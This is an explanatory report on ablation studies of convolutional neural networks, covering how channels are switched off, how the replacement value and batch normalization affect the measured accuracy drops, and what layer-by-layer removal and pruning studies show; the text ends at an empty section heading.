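# What removing channels reveals about the layers of a convolutional neural network

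## Channels, layers and the ablation experiment

A convolutional neural network is a type of artificial neural network used mainly for images. It passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a stack of number grids from the grids before it. In a classifier, the last layer gives one probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "ambulance" or "bedroom". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the labels come out right on a large collection of images. Because nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, what each intermediate grid stands for remains an open question after training. One way to investigate is to switch off a small part of the trained network and see which images it now gets wrong. Researchers call this ablation, and in a convolutional network they usually switch off a channel.

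### From an image to feature maps

The input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer applies a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, for instance 7 by 7 positions by 3 colours. At a given position in the image, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is large where the image patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The layer then shifts the filter by a step and repeats the calculation until it has a grid with one number per position.

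The network applies the same filter at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than one in which each unit has its own connection to every pixel (Hadji and Wildes, 2018, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*). That paper uses "channel" and "feature map" for the same thing. In this report, a channel is one of the parallel outputs of a layer, computed by one filter, and a feature map is the grid of values that the channel produces for one image. Many papers say "unit" where this report says "channel".

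For a filter that moves one pixel at a time, the value of channel c at position p is

a(c, p) = max( 0, b(c) + Σᵢ Σ_q w(c, i, q) · x(i, p + q) )

where x(i, ·) is the i-th input grid, q runs over the positions inside the filter window, w holds the filter's weights and b(c) is its bias. The outer max(0, ·) is the activation function, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Some non-linear step of this kind is necessary, since several plain convolutions in a row would amount to a single larger one.

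*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an eight-layer network. Its first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving two pixels at a time. After the ReLU, pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and a further step evens out contrast across the maps. The result is 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. The second layer takes all 96 as its input, so each of its filters has weights for every channel of the first. Removing a channel therefore rarely has only a local effect, because every filter in the next layer loses one of its inputs. Three more convolutional layers follow, and the last leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, combine these into one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,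 and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

Each value in a feature map depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats this region as the key quantity for tracing a feature back to the input that produced it. In Zeiler and Fergus's first layer, the region is 7 pixels wide. After pooling it is 11, because each pooled value draws on three neighbouring positions two pixels apart (7 + 2 + 2). Every later filter wider than one position widens the region further, and each step that skips positions makes it grow faster from then on. A late channel, unlike a first-layer channel, can therefore respond to something as large as a whole dog.

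The theoretical receptive field is only an upper limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence within the field follows a Gaussian distribution, and that the area with real influence fills only a fraction of the field. The size of a late channel's theoretical field is therefore weak evidence that the channel responds to whole objects.

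### The usual account of depth

Textbooks commonly say that early layers (those near the input image) respond to edges and colours, middle layers to textures and parts of objects, and late layers (those near the output) to whole objects. This account came from pictures of what makes channels respond, and it is older than most of the removal experiments.

Zeiler and Fergus produced the best-known set of visualizations. For each channel, they searched a set of validation images for the nine strongest responses. They then set every other value in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately backwards, layer by layer, to get a pattern of pixels. The patterns in layer 2 were corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 had textures such as meshes, and also text. Layer 4 had more class-specific items, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had entire objects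 in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Four years later, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed much the same order in another network, GoogLeNet, with edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. It generated images that show what a channel responds to, instead of working backwards from photographs. In its appendix, textures are still very local in the layers named 3a and 3b, and parts such as dogs' eyes appear in 4a, just after a pooling step.

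The results from two methods and two networks agree, which is some evidence for them, but Hadji and Wildes list reasons for caution. Interpreting the pictures is subjective, and the people who devised the method usually do it. Images generated for early layers do not always show edges, and some retain most of the photograph. In one study they cite, researchers replaced a strong response with random noise, ran it backwards through Zeiler and Fergus's procedure, and got a similar picture. This suggests that some of the structure in these images comes from the backward pass and not from the channel.

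The pictures also don't show whether the network's answers depend on the channel. Zeiler and Fergus's paper contains an "ablation study", but it differs from the experiment in this report because they deleted whole layers and trained each reduced network from scratch. In their copy of an earlier network, the share of validation images for which the right class was missing from the top five guesses rose from 18.1% to 22.1% without two middle convolutional layers, to 22.4% without the two fully connected ones, and to 50.1% without all four. Those figures measure what a shallower design can learn, not what a particular channel was doing in the original network.

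### Switching off a channel

The basic experiment runs as follows.

1. The researcher takes a network whose training is over and a set of labelled images that played no part in it, runs the images through, and records the accuracy on each class.
2. She picks one channel, or a set of channels, in a convolutional layer.
3. She switches it off, in most studies by making its feature map zero for every image (other replacement values are possible, and the choice can affect the result).
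4. She leaves all the other weights as they were and does not retrain.
5. She runs the same images again, records the accuracy again, and subtracts.

To survey a whole layer, the experimenter restores each channel before removing the next. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this, removing each channel by setting its filter's weights and bias to zero. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set the channel's output to zero directly.

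The ablation experiment and its name come from brain research. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to see which abilities they lost. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) explicitly borrowed this approach, damaging a network in a controlled way and then testing what it could still do.

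Researchers test the network on held-out images because it can do well on its training images partly by memorizing them, and the experiment is meant to measure the loss in its ability to classify new images. Held-out images also matter when the researcher removes a set of channels chosen for the damage each does when removed alone, since some will have looked damaging by chance. To address this, Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on the training images and measured the effect of removing them on separate validation images.

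Retraining is not allowed after a channel is removed because it would let the remaining weights adapt. Meyes and colleagues found that a single round of retraining restored most of the accuracy lost to ablation. Accuracy measured after retraining shows whether the network can manage without the channel after adapting. This is mainly what matters to people who shrink networks to save computation, but it reveals less about what the channel originally contributed.

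These papers use conflicting terms for depth. Zhou and colleagues, like most authors, call the layers near the image "lower", but Meyes and colleagues call them "upper". The terms "early" and "late" avoid this confusion.

### Two measures of the loss

Let A(k) be the intact network's accuracy on the images of class k, and A(k without c) its accuracy on the same images with channel c off. The class accuracy drop is

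D(k,c) = A(k) − A(k without c)

and, for K classes with equally many test images, the overall accuracy drop is the plain average

D(c) = (1/K) · Σₖ D(k,c).

If the classes differ in size, the average has to weight each class by its number of images. Zhou and colleagues define both measures, and in each of their two test sets the classes are the same size. The ImageNet set has 50 images for each of 1,000 object classes, and the Places set has 200 for each of 365 kinds of scene.

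Suppose a network distinguishes 10 classes and the test set has 100 images of each. Switching off one channel makes the network misclassify 30 images of one class that it used to get right, and changes nothing else. Accuracy on that class falls by 30 percentage points, while overall accuracy falls by 3 points, or 30 images out of 1,000. With 1,000 classes of 100 images each, the same damage would lower overall accuracy by only 0.03 points, which is easy to overlook.

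An overall drop of 3 points could also come from a channel whose removal makes the network classify 3 fewer images correctly in each of the ten classes. The average is the same for both channels, although they plainly do different jobs. It can also hide damage altogether, because both measures are net figures and D(k,c) can be negative. Both Zhou and colleagues and Meyes and colleagues saw some classes improve after a removal. If the network classifies 30 fewer images correctly in one class and 30 more in another, the overall drop is zero.

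Class drops are also imprecise, because each class has only 50 images and one image is worth 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues often summarize a channel by its largest class drop, and the largest of a thousand such numbers will tend to be above zero by chance alone. A drop of a few points in a single ImageNet class is therefore weak evidence that the channel matters to that class, though chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points.

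Papers measure accuracy differently, so comparing their results also needs care. Bau and colleagues test each class against all the others combined, with the two sides balanced, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Guessing among all 365 scene classes would be right 0.27% of the time. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which applies ablation to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50, reports accuracy after removal divided by accuracy before. By that measure, a class that falls from 90% to 60% keeps two thirds of its accuracy and one that falls from 40% to 10% keeps a quarter, although both have the same D(k,c).

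### Mattering and encoding

Studies of this kind address up to three questions: whether a channel matters to the network, for which classes it matters, and what it encodes. Their conclusions often differ because they address different questions. The overall drop is evidence of whether the channel matters, with the limitations just described, and the list of class drops shows which classes it matters for, but neither shows what it encodes. If removing a channel ruins recognition of only the class "ski resort", the channel might respond to snow, fir trees or chalet roofs, and the drops could be identical in all three cases. Telling these apart requires looking at the images and at where in them the channel is active.

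A channel can also encode something recognizable that has little effect on the network's decision. When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car, they found that the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting channels, describes channels in a late layer of the Inception V3 network that respond sporadically across all classes and mostly to the wrong regions, sometimes the border of the image. It suggests that removing them may save memory or time without reducing accuracy.

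When a channel is active on trees, Bau and colleagues ask whether the match is a spurious correlation or whether the channel has a causal role in the network's output. They measure the match and the role separately, testing the role by removing the channel. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) keeps the same division. It ranks channels by how strongly they favour one region of one photograph, the tail of a Birman cat, and then removes them. In that experiment, the ranking predicted the effect of removal on the probability of "Birman".

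Hadji and Wildes doubt that ablation can reveal what a network has learned, because it tests heavily intertwined components in isolation. They would like to see coordinated removals of several components, and test images labeled for textures, parts and objects. Much of their criticism is aimed at studies that add or delete whole building blocks to gain a few points of accuracy, but it also applies to single channels. If removing a channel causes no drop, the channel may do nothing, or another channel may supply the same information. The objection is strongest against claims about what a channel encodes. Ablation can establish that a class loses 30 points without a channel, but calling that channel a snow detector takes further evidence.

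## Ways of switching off a channel

The measured effect of removing a channel on a class's accuracy depends partly on what the experimenter puts in the channel's place. The next layer's filters still have weights for that channel, so they need some value as input. Researchers have used zeros, averages, values from other images and fitted constants, and this choice can determine whether a channel looks important or dispensable.

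### Zeros in the feature map

The simplest method is to let the layer compute the channel's feature map as usual, then set every value in it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed whole feature maps this way in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They stress that they changed activations, not weights, so the filter stayed the same. The next layer's filters lose one term from their sums but keep their biases, and the channel no longer passes on any information about the image.

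After a ReLU, a channel normally outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. If a channel responds to snow, replacing its output with zeros gives the next layer the same map it would receive from that channel for a photograph without snow. Zero is therefore a fairly mild replacement, but it is not neutral, because for a photograph of a ski resort it falsely indicates that there is no snow. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on ablation in language models, objects that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. This objection is weaker for a ReLU channel, which is often at zero anyway, than for a component whose values are both positive and negative.

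### Zeros in the filter, and batch normalization

Zhou and colleagues set the filter's weights and bias to zero instead. If the ReLU directly follows the convolution, the result is the same, since max(0, 0) is zero at every position. In many networks, though, another step called batch normalization comes in between. It keeps the average and spread of each channel's values steady during training. For a convolution output z it computes

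y = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale γ and the shift β. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. A finished network normally uses stored values, and these stay the same when a researcher zeroes the filter.

Take a channel with scale 1, shift 0.5, stored mean −1 and standard deviation 1. With the filter at zero, z is 0 everywhere, so y = 1 · (0 + 1) / 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ReLU lets positive values through, and the next layer receives 1.5 at every position of every image. In the intact network this channel averages 0.5 before the ReLU, so the supposedly silent channel now sits a full standard deviation above its average. Had the stored mean been +1, the same operation would have given −0.5, the ReLU would have turned that into zero, and the channel really would have been off. Other combinations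 give other values for the example channel:

| What the researcher sets to zero | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| The feature map, after the ReLU | 0 |
| The filter's weights and bias | 1.5 |
| Weights, bias and shift | 1.0 |
| Weights, bias and scale | 0.5 |
| Weights, bias, scale and shift | 0 |

*Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) notes that batch normalization can turn a zero input into a nonzero output unless the biases are also zero. As the table shows, zeroing the shift is not enough if the stored mean is nonzero. "We zeroed the filter" can also refer to at least two operations. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports one experiment that zeroed only the filter weights and a variation that also zeroed the scale and shift.

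A leftover constant holds no information about the image, but it acts like an extra bias in the next layer. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) notes that convolving a constant map gives a constant everywhere except near the padding, the rim of zeros that many layers add around their input. In a late map of 7 by 7 positions, 24 of the 49 lie on the border, so a 3-by-3 filter would overlap the padding at almost half the positions.

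### Deleting the filter from the architecture

People who want a smaller network delete the channel. *ResRep* (2020) describes this as removing the channel from its own layer and the matching input channel from every filter in the next. *Manipulating Identical Filter Redundancy for Efficient Pruning on Deep and Complicated CNN* (2021) counts the channel's batch normalization parameters as part of the filter, so they are removed too and leave no constant behind. If nothing else changes, the predictions are the same as when the channel's map is set to zero after the ReLU, because a zero map adds nothing to the next layer's sums. Unlike zeroing, deletion also saves memory and computation.

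This makes one recent result hard to interpret. *Dissecting deep models* (2026) compares removing filters with zeroing them in VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, and ResNet-50, using medical images of brain tumors, prostatic hyperplasia and breast cancer. According to its abstract, removal can sometimes mislead by overemphasizing or suppressing features, while zeroing better preserves "structural fidelity" and gives more stable explanations. But simply deleting a filter and zeroing its output after the ReLU give the same predictions, so any difference in predictions must have another source. Two possible sources are zeroing before batch normalization and adjusting the rest of the network after removal. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes or the exact operations, and on its own it is weak support for preferring zeroing in general.

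### Shortcuts in residual networks

ResNet-50 is a residual network, and in such a network information has a way around the ablated channel. The layers come in blocks, and each block adds its own result to its input:

y = F(x) + x

Here F(x) is the output of the block's convolutions, and x reaches the sum along a shortcut that skips them. In most blocks the shortcut leaves x unchanged.

In a residual network, zeroing a channel in the output of a block's last convolution removes only what that block adds to the channel. If channel 40 enters the block with the value 3 at some position and the convolution adds 2, the next block receives 3 instead of 5. Zeroing the channel after the addition removes the whole value, but the next block may then add a new value to channel 40, computed from the other channels. A small accuracy drop after zeroing only the convolution's output therefore shows that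 the network can do without this block's contribution to channel 40, but it doesn't show that the network can do without the channel.

Zero also has a different meaning here. A standard residual block has no ReLU between its last convolution and the addition, so F(x) can be negative, and setting one of its channels to zero leaves the matching channel of x unchanged by the addition. Deleting a channel is also harder, because F(x) and x must have the same number of channels to be added.

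An ablation study of a modern network therefore has to specify exactly where it intervenes. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, record a channel's activation after the convolution but before batch normalization, ReLU and the addition. That is a reasonable place to measure a channel, but setting the activation to zero there would not reliably silence the channel, for the reasons just given.

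### Averages and values from other images

Mean replacement replaces a channel's values with their average over many images. The average can be a single number for the whole map or a separate number for each position. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that replacing a neuron with any constant is the same as removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. If a neuron has mean output m and connects to a neuron in the next layer with weight w, replacing it with its mean changes that next neuron's bias from b to b + w · m, while replacing it with zero leaves the bias unchanged.

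Replacing a channel by its mean can disturb the network less than setting it to zero. For example, a channel whose value is 5 on every image provides no information, and replacing it by its mean changes nothing, whereas zero would shift every sum in the next layer. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) therefore predicts that mean replacement changes the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) less than zeroing does. Li and Janson (2024) state in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the network depends linearly on the component and error is measured by squared distance. Deep networks are usually far from linear, and the mean can then be a very poor choice. If a ReLU channel that detects snow is at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Mean replacement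 then gives the next layer a weak signal of snow on every image.

Resample ablation replaces the channel's whole map with its map from another, randomly chosen image, so the channel's own values are realistic, including their arrangement over positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across a set of inputs and preserve information that is constant, so the choice of set matters.

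But replacing a channel's map with one from another image also brings in information about that other image. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

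### Whether zero or the mean does more damage

In an appendix, Morcos and colleagues removed more and more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They set each removed channel either to zero or to its mean, with a separate mean for every position in the map. Setting channels to zero was significantly less damaging, and they used this method in all their other experiments.

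Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and items of clothing), and averaged over dozens of networks for each setting. On the greyscale sets, for networks with ReLUs and dropout, setting a neuron's output to zero did less harm than setting it to its mean, with large differences in the second layer. When a penalty on large weights replaced dropout, the results were less clear, and the mean sometimes did less harm. The order in which they removed the neurons also affected the results.

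Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Li and Janson argue that later layers then learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit carries no information, which would make zero a fair replacement. This fits Amjad and colleagues' results, although neither paper tests this explanation. Li and Janson add that dropout also encourages redundancy between units, so a small drop in performance in such a network may partly reflect how it was trained.

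In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the order tends to reverse. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was "too aggressive" and required more components to stay in the network to maintain good performance. The paper's explanation is that every component of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared running sum, so a zero can push later components outside their usual range. Residual convolutional networks have a similar running sum, so it seems unsafe to assume that Morcos and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 holds for them too.

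### Damage from the replacement itself

These disagreements arise because an ablation both removes the channel's information about the image, which Li and Janson call deletion, and inserts a value that later layers respond to, which they call spoofing. The new value may make the network respond as it would to a different image. It may also conflict with the remaining channels, creating a combination that no training image produced. If the snow channel is set to zero while the channels for white slopes and ski lifts are strongly active, the later layers receive a pattern they were never trained on, and this alone can make their output wrong.

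Li and Janson concede that almost any intervention creates an unfamiliar combination of activations, since the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value. Such a combination does harm only when later computation responds to the difference.

To keep the harm as small as possible, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component by the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

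where M(X) is the intact network's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over inputs. There is no formula for a*. Li and Janson generally start at the mean and improve the constant step by step by gradient descent, without touching the network's weights. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, runs this search for up to 1,000 steps and ends it early if the loss on separate validation data stops improving.

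No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are fixed values, so neither can do better than the best fixed value. The expected loss of a random replacement, such as a map from another image, is an average over the losses of fixed values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. All of these methods remove all the information the component provided about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes to spoofing.

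They measured the effect in GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task in which it has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a value from another input. By their reasoning, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero. I would not apply these proportions to convolutional classifiers, where zero is often an ordinary value, but they show that the replacement value can account for most of a measured effect.

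### Repeating the test with two values

An easier check is to run the same ablation twice with different replacements. Suppose overall accuracy falls by 30 points when a set of channels is set to zero and by 12 points when each channel is set to its mean. Both versions remove the same information, so at least 18 of the 30 points come from using zeros rather than from losing that information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation first, then repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason.

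Agreement between the results of setting a channel to zero and setting it to its mean is less informative than disagreement. A rarely active channel has a mean close to zero, so the two tests are nearly identical. Even when the replacement values are very different, both can harm the network's performance.

Measuring the drop in accuracy on a single class takes extra care when a channel is replaced with a constant. If the researcher computed the mean, or searched for the optimal constant, on images of ski resorts alone, the constant would push every image towards "ski resort". Accuracy on that class might then hold up or even rise while accuracy on other classes fell. The researcher should therefore use images of all classes to choose the constant, and should also report the accuracy drops for the other classes.

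### Ablation and removal with retraining

Fitting a constant isn't retraining, because it leaves every surviving weight unchanged. At most, it amounts to changing the next layer's biases, as in Amjad and colleagues' formula. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) first ablates neurons by replacing them with their means, which it folds into the next layer's biases. It then retrains the network with brief fine-tuning, during which the remaining weights adapt to the loss.

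If removing channels lowers accuracy by 12 points and fine-tuning restores 10 of them, an ablation study should report the 12-point drop, minus any part caused by the value that replaced the channels' output.

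## Removing a fixed share of channels from each layer

To compare layers, a researcher can remove the same share of channels from each layer in turn, restoring one layer before damaging the next, and plot the drop in accuracy against depth. Measured profiles are less orderly than the textbook account suggests. In that account, early layers detect edges and colours that every class needs, so damage there should reduce accuracy the most. Late layers hold the features that tell one class from another, and damaging them should mainly reduce accuracy on particular classes.

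### A tenth and a quarter of each layer in VGG-19

In 2019 Meyes and colleagues measured a depth profile for VGG-19, a plain stack of 16 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. Their version used batch normalization and was trained on ImageNet, and they did not retrain it after removing filters. They removed up to 25% of the filters in each convolutional layer and plotted the results for 10% and 25%. They chose the filters by similarity rather than at random. Each filter in a layer served once as a reference, and they removed it together with the filters whose normalized weights were closest to its own. For a layer of 512 filters, they therefore made 512 separate removals of each size, and the profile shows the average drop in accuracy. They measured both top-1 accuracy, where the network's first guess has to be right, and top-5 accuracy, where the right class has to be among its first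 five guesses.

The paper numbers layers as high as 49, although the network has only 16 convolutional layers. The numbers fit the order in which the software library PyTorch lists the network's operations, counting every convolution, normalization, ReLU and pooling step from zero. In that order, all eight numbers in the paper's results correspond to convolutions. The usual layer names give the block and the position within it, so conv4_3 is the third convolution of the fourth block.

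| Number in the paper | Layer | Channels | 10% and 25% of them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | conv2_1 | 128 | 13 and 32 | Much larger drop at 25% than at 10% |
| 14 | conv3_1 | 256 | 26 and 64 | At 25%, an unusually large drop for one example class |
| 17 | conv3_2 | 256 | 26 and 64 | Much larger drop at 25% than at 10% |
| 20 | conv3_3 | 256 | 26 and 64 | Much larger drop at 25% than at 10% |
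| 33 | conv4_3 | 512 | 51 and 128 | One of the two largest drops |
| 40 | conv5_1 | 512 | 51 and 128 | Almost no reaction to the larger removal |
| 46 | conv5_3 | 512 | 51 and 128 | One of the two largest drops |
| 49 | conv5_4 | 512 | 51 and 128 | Small overall drop, with gains for some classes |

The peaks at conv4_3 and conv5_3 appear in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. They stand out most when 10% of the filters are removed and less at 25%. The paper plots the drops but doesn't give a number for any single layer, so the profile is better for ranking the layers than for measuring the size of each effect.

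This order surprised Meyes and colleagues, who had expected the layers nearest the image to matter most because these are supposed to hold general features that many classes share. They suggest that other parts of the network duplicate the features of the early layers but not those of conv4_3 and conv5_3. Similarly, they suggest that the features of conv5_1 might have duplicates in other layers or in other filters of the same layer. But VGG-19 has no shortcuts, so conv5_2 has to compute everything from the maps of conv5_1. A duplicate in an earlier layer can only help if it gets through the surviving channels of conv5_1, so the spare capacity has to be in conv5_1 itself.

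Part of the two peaks may also come from the method of removal rather than from lost information. Meyes and colleagues set the filters' weights and biases to zero and state that this eliminates any activation. In a network with batch normalization, it may instead leave a constant, as explained above, and the paper describes no step to prevent this. These constants vary from channel to channel and could well be larger in some layers than in others. Repeating the experiment with the feature maps set to zero after the ReLU would show how much the constants contribute to the peaks.

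The profile also varied by class. Among five example classes, class 50 lost far more top-5 accuracy than the others when 10% of the channels in conv2_1 or conv3_3 were removed, but less than the others when they were removed from conv4_3. At 25%, its drop was far above average in conv3_1 and far below average in the next layer, conv3_2. Meyes and colleagues conclude that layers are to some degree class-selective. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only five of 1,000 classes, and averaging over hundreds of removals does not correct for unrepresentative images among the 50 used to test each class. Some classes improved, mostly after small removals and in layers with little overall effect, such as conv5_4.

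In a separate experiment, Meyes and colleagues retrained the network after removing filters. They removed a random quarter of the filters in conv4_3 or conv5_3, froze all earlier layers, trained the rest, and repeated the process. With about 80% of the layer's filters gone, top-5 accuracy was still within 4 points of the original. The two layers that looked most important could therefore lose most of their filters with little lasting loss of accuracy, so the peaks do not show that the task requires so many filters at that depth.

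### Half of each layer in small networks

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, used much smaller networks whose layers are easier to compare. Each network has three convolutional layers of 64 channels, so removing the same share from each layer removes the same number of channels. The networks as described have no batch normalization, so zeroing a filter's weights and bias sets its output to zero. The three networks classified handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and items of clothing, with accuracies of 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% respectively.

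Removing a small share of a layer's units changed accuracy only slightly, so Meyes and colleagues report the results of removing half. For each layer, they removed a random half of the units in 100 separate trials, without retraining the network, and averaged the change in accuracy for each class. In the digit network, accuracy fell most for 7 and least for 3. Removing units from the last convolutional layer accounted for an especially large part of the losses for 2 and 7, while the losses for 1, 8 and 9 were spread more evenly over the three layers.

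Meyes and colleagues first interpret the difference between 7 and 3 as one of capacity, with the network using more of its units to recognize a 7. They then suggest that the network may instead represent 3 more redundantly, so that accuracy on 3 falls less when half the units are removed. These explanations are almost opposites, because under the second the network could use more units for 3, the more robust class. The accuracy drops aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

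They also tested whether removing channels hurt performance most on the classes that were hardest for the intact network. The rank correlation was 0.60 for the Japanese characters, 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits. With only ten classes in each network, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level.

With half of the first convolutional layer removed, the network for Japanese characters lost 30.9 points on one class and 0.4 on another. Meyes and colleagues projected each layer's activations onto two dimensions and checked how often an image's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. This measure hardly changed in the layers after the damage, and the misclassified images still formed separate clusters until the output layer. They interpret this as a small distortion in the first layer that grew on its way through the network. A two-dimensional projection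 can miss small shifts, so it is weak evidence for where the harm arose. The experiment does show that a class can fail because of damage several layers before the failure becomes visible.

### What pruning studies add

People who prune networks also compare layers, but they look for the channels whose removal does the least harm, rather than measuring the average damage from removing channels at random. Suppose 25 of a layer's 100 channels are essential and the other 75 do nothing. Careful pruning could remove all 75 without harm, but removing 25 channels at random would take out about six essential ones and could do serious damage. The layer would therefore look highly dispensable in a pruning study but highly important in a fixed-share ablation.

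In *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ameen and Vadera (2026) tested channels one at a time by masking a channel, measuring the change in loss on a small batch of images, and restoring the channel. They used a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among many options, to choose which channel to test next. They then deleted the channels that looked safest to remove, without fine-tuning the network afterwards. The table gives the percentage of channels they removed when pruning one layer at a time. In every case, the better of their two algorithms kept accuracy at or slightly above the original.

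| Network and images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 12.5 | 18.8 | – | – | – |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 21.9 | – |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.6 | – |
| ConvNet, house numbers | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 21.9 | – |
| AlexNet, flowers | 6.3 | 14.1 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| AlexNet, birds | 6.3 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

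Ameen and Vadera expected later layers to tolerate more removal, and they found this in most of the smaller networks. AlexNet is the exception, since the share of channels removed doesn't keep rising after the second layer. They suggest that because AlexNet was first trained on ImageNet, some of its earlier filters may be of little use for flowers or birds. This explanation fits the second layer better than the first, from which they removed only 6 of 96 channels in both tasks.

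The trend in the smaller networks is also weaker evidence than it looks. The method takes the number of channels to delete as an input, so each percentage is a lower bound on what the layer could have lost. The third and fourth layers of the ConvNets also have 64 channels, while the first two have 32, so greater tolerance in later layers could come from their width as much as from their depth.

*CoSeP* (Levin and Singer, 2025) determines how many channels to keep. It describes each channel by how well its average activation separates each pair of classes, groups channels with similar descriptions, and keeps one from each group. Levin and Singer find more redundancy in later layers and generally keep a smaller share of channels there in VGG-16 and VGG-19, though this trend sometimes reverses in the last block. The pattern is less regular in DenseNet, which has many skip connections between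 layers. Levin and Singer fine-tune after pruning each layer, so their final accuracies do not measure the damage caused by removing channels.

Their result for VGG-19 can be reconciled with the 2019 profile, in which conv5_3 was one of the two most sensitive layers, because the experiments differed. Levin and Singer chose which channels to remove and let the network adapt, and their VGG-19 distinguished 100 classes of small images. Meyes and colleagues averaged over all groups of similar filters, in a network that had 1,000 classes and was not allowed to adapt. Even if a late layer has many near-duplicate filters, removing a whole group of similar ones at once can still hurt performance.

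*CoSeP* also uses "redundant" in a narrow sense, measuring how much channels overlap in the classes they separate, which can hide differences in what they detect. For example, the method might treat a channel that responds to fur and one that responds to whiskers as duplicates if both separate cats from trucks.

In *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025) report an even steeper trend in a shortened VGG network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They identified the small set of labels that each filter mainly supports, then cut the connections between filters in neighbouring layers wherever the two filters shared no label. The share of connections they cut rose from 50% at layer 6 to 64%, 74%, 90% and 90% at layers 7 to 10. Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75.8%, and a short round of fine-tuning restored it.

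These percentages refer to connections, so a 90% cut doesn't remove 90% of the channels. They also depend largely on how many labels each filter supports, which averages about 2.45 in layer 9 and 4.61 in layer 10. If the labels were spread at random over 100 classes, two such filters would share no labels about 89% of the time, which is close to the reported 90%. The trend therefore reflects filters supporting fewer labels in later layers. The high accuracy shows that the connections between filters with different labels were mostly unnecessary.

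Accuracy depends heavily on which connections are removed. When Tzach and colleagues removed the same shares at random, accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing. Brief retraining raised it to only 61% when they had cut whole filter-to-filter connections, and 68% when they had cut individual weights. A layer's depth alone therefore does not determine how much removal it tolerates.

### Critical, neutral and detrimental channels

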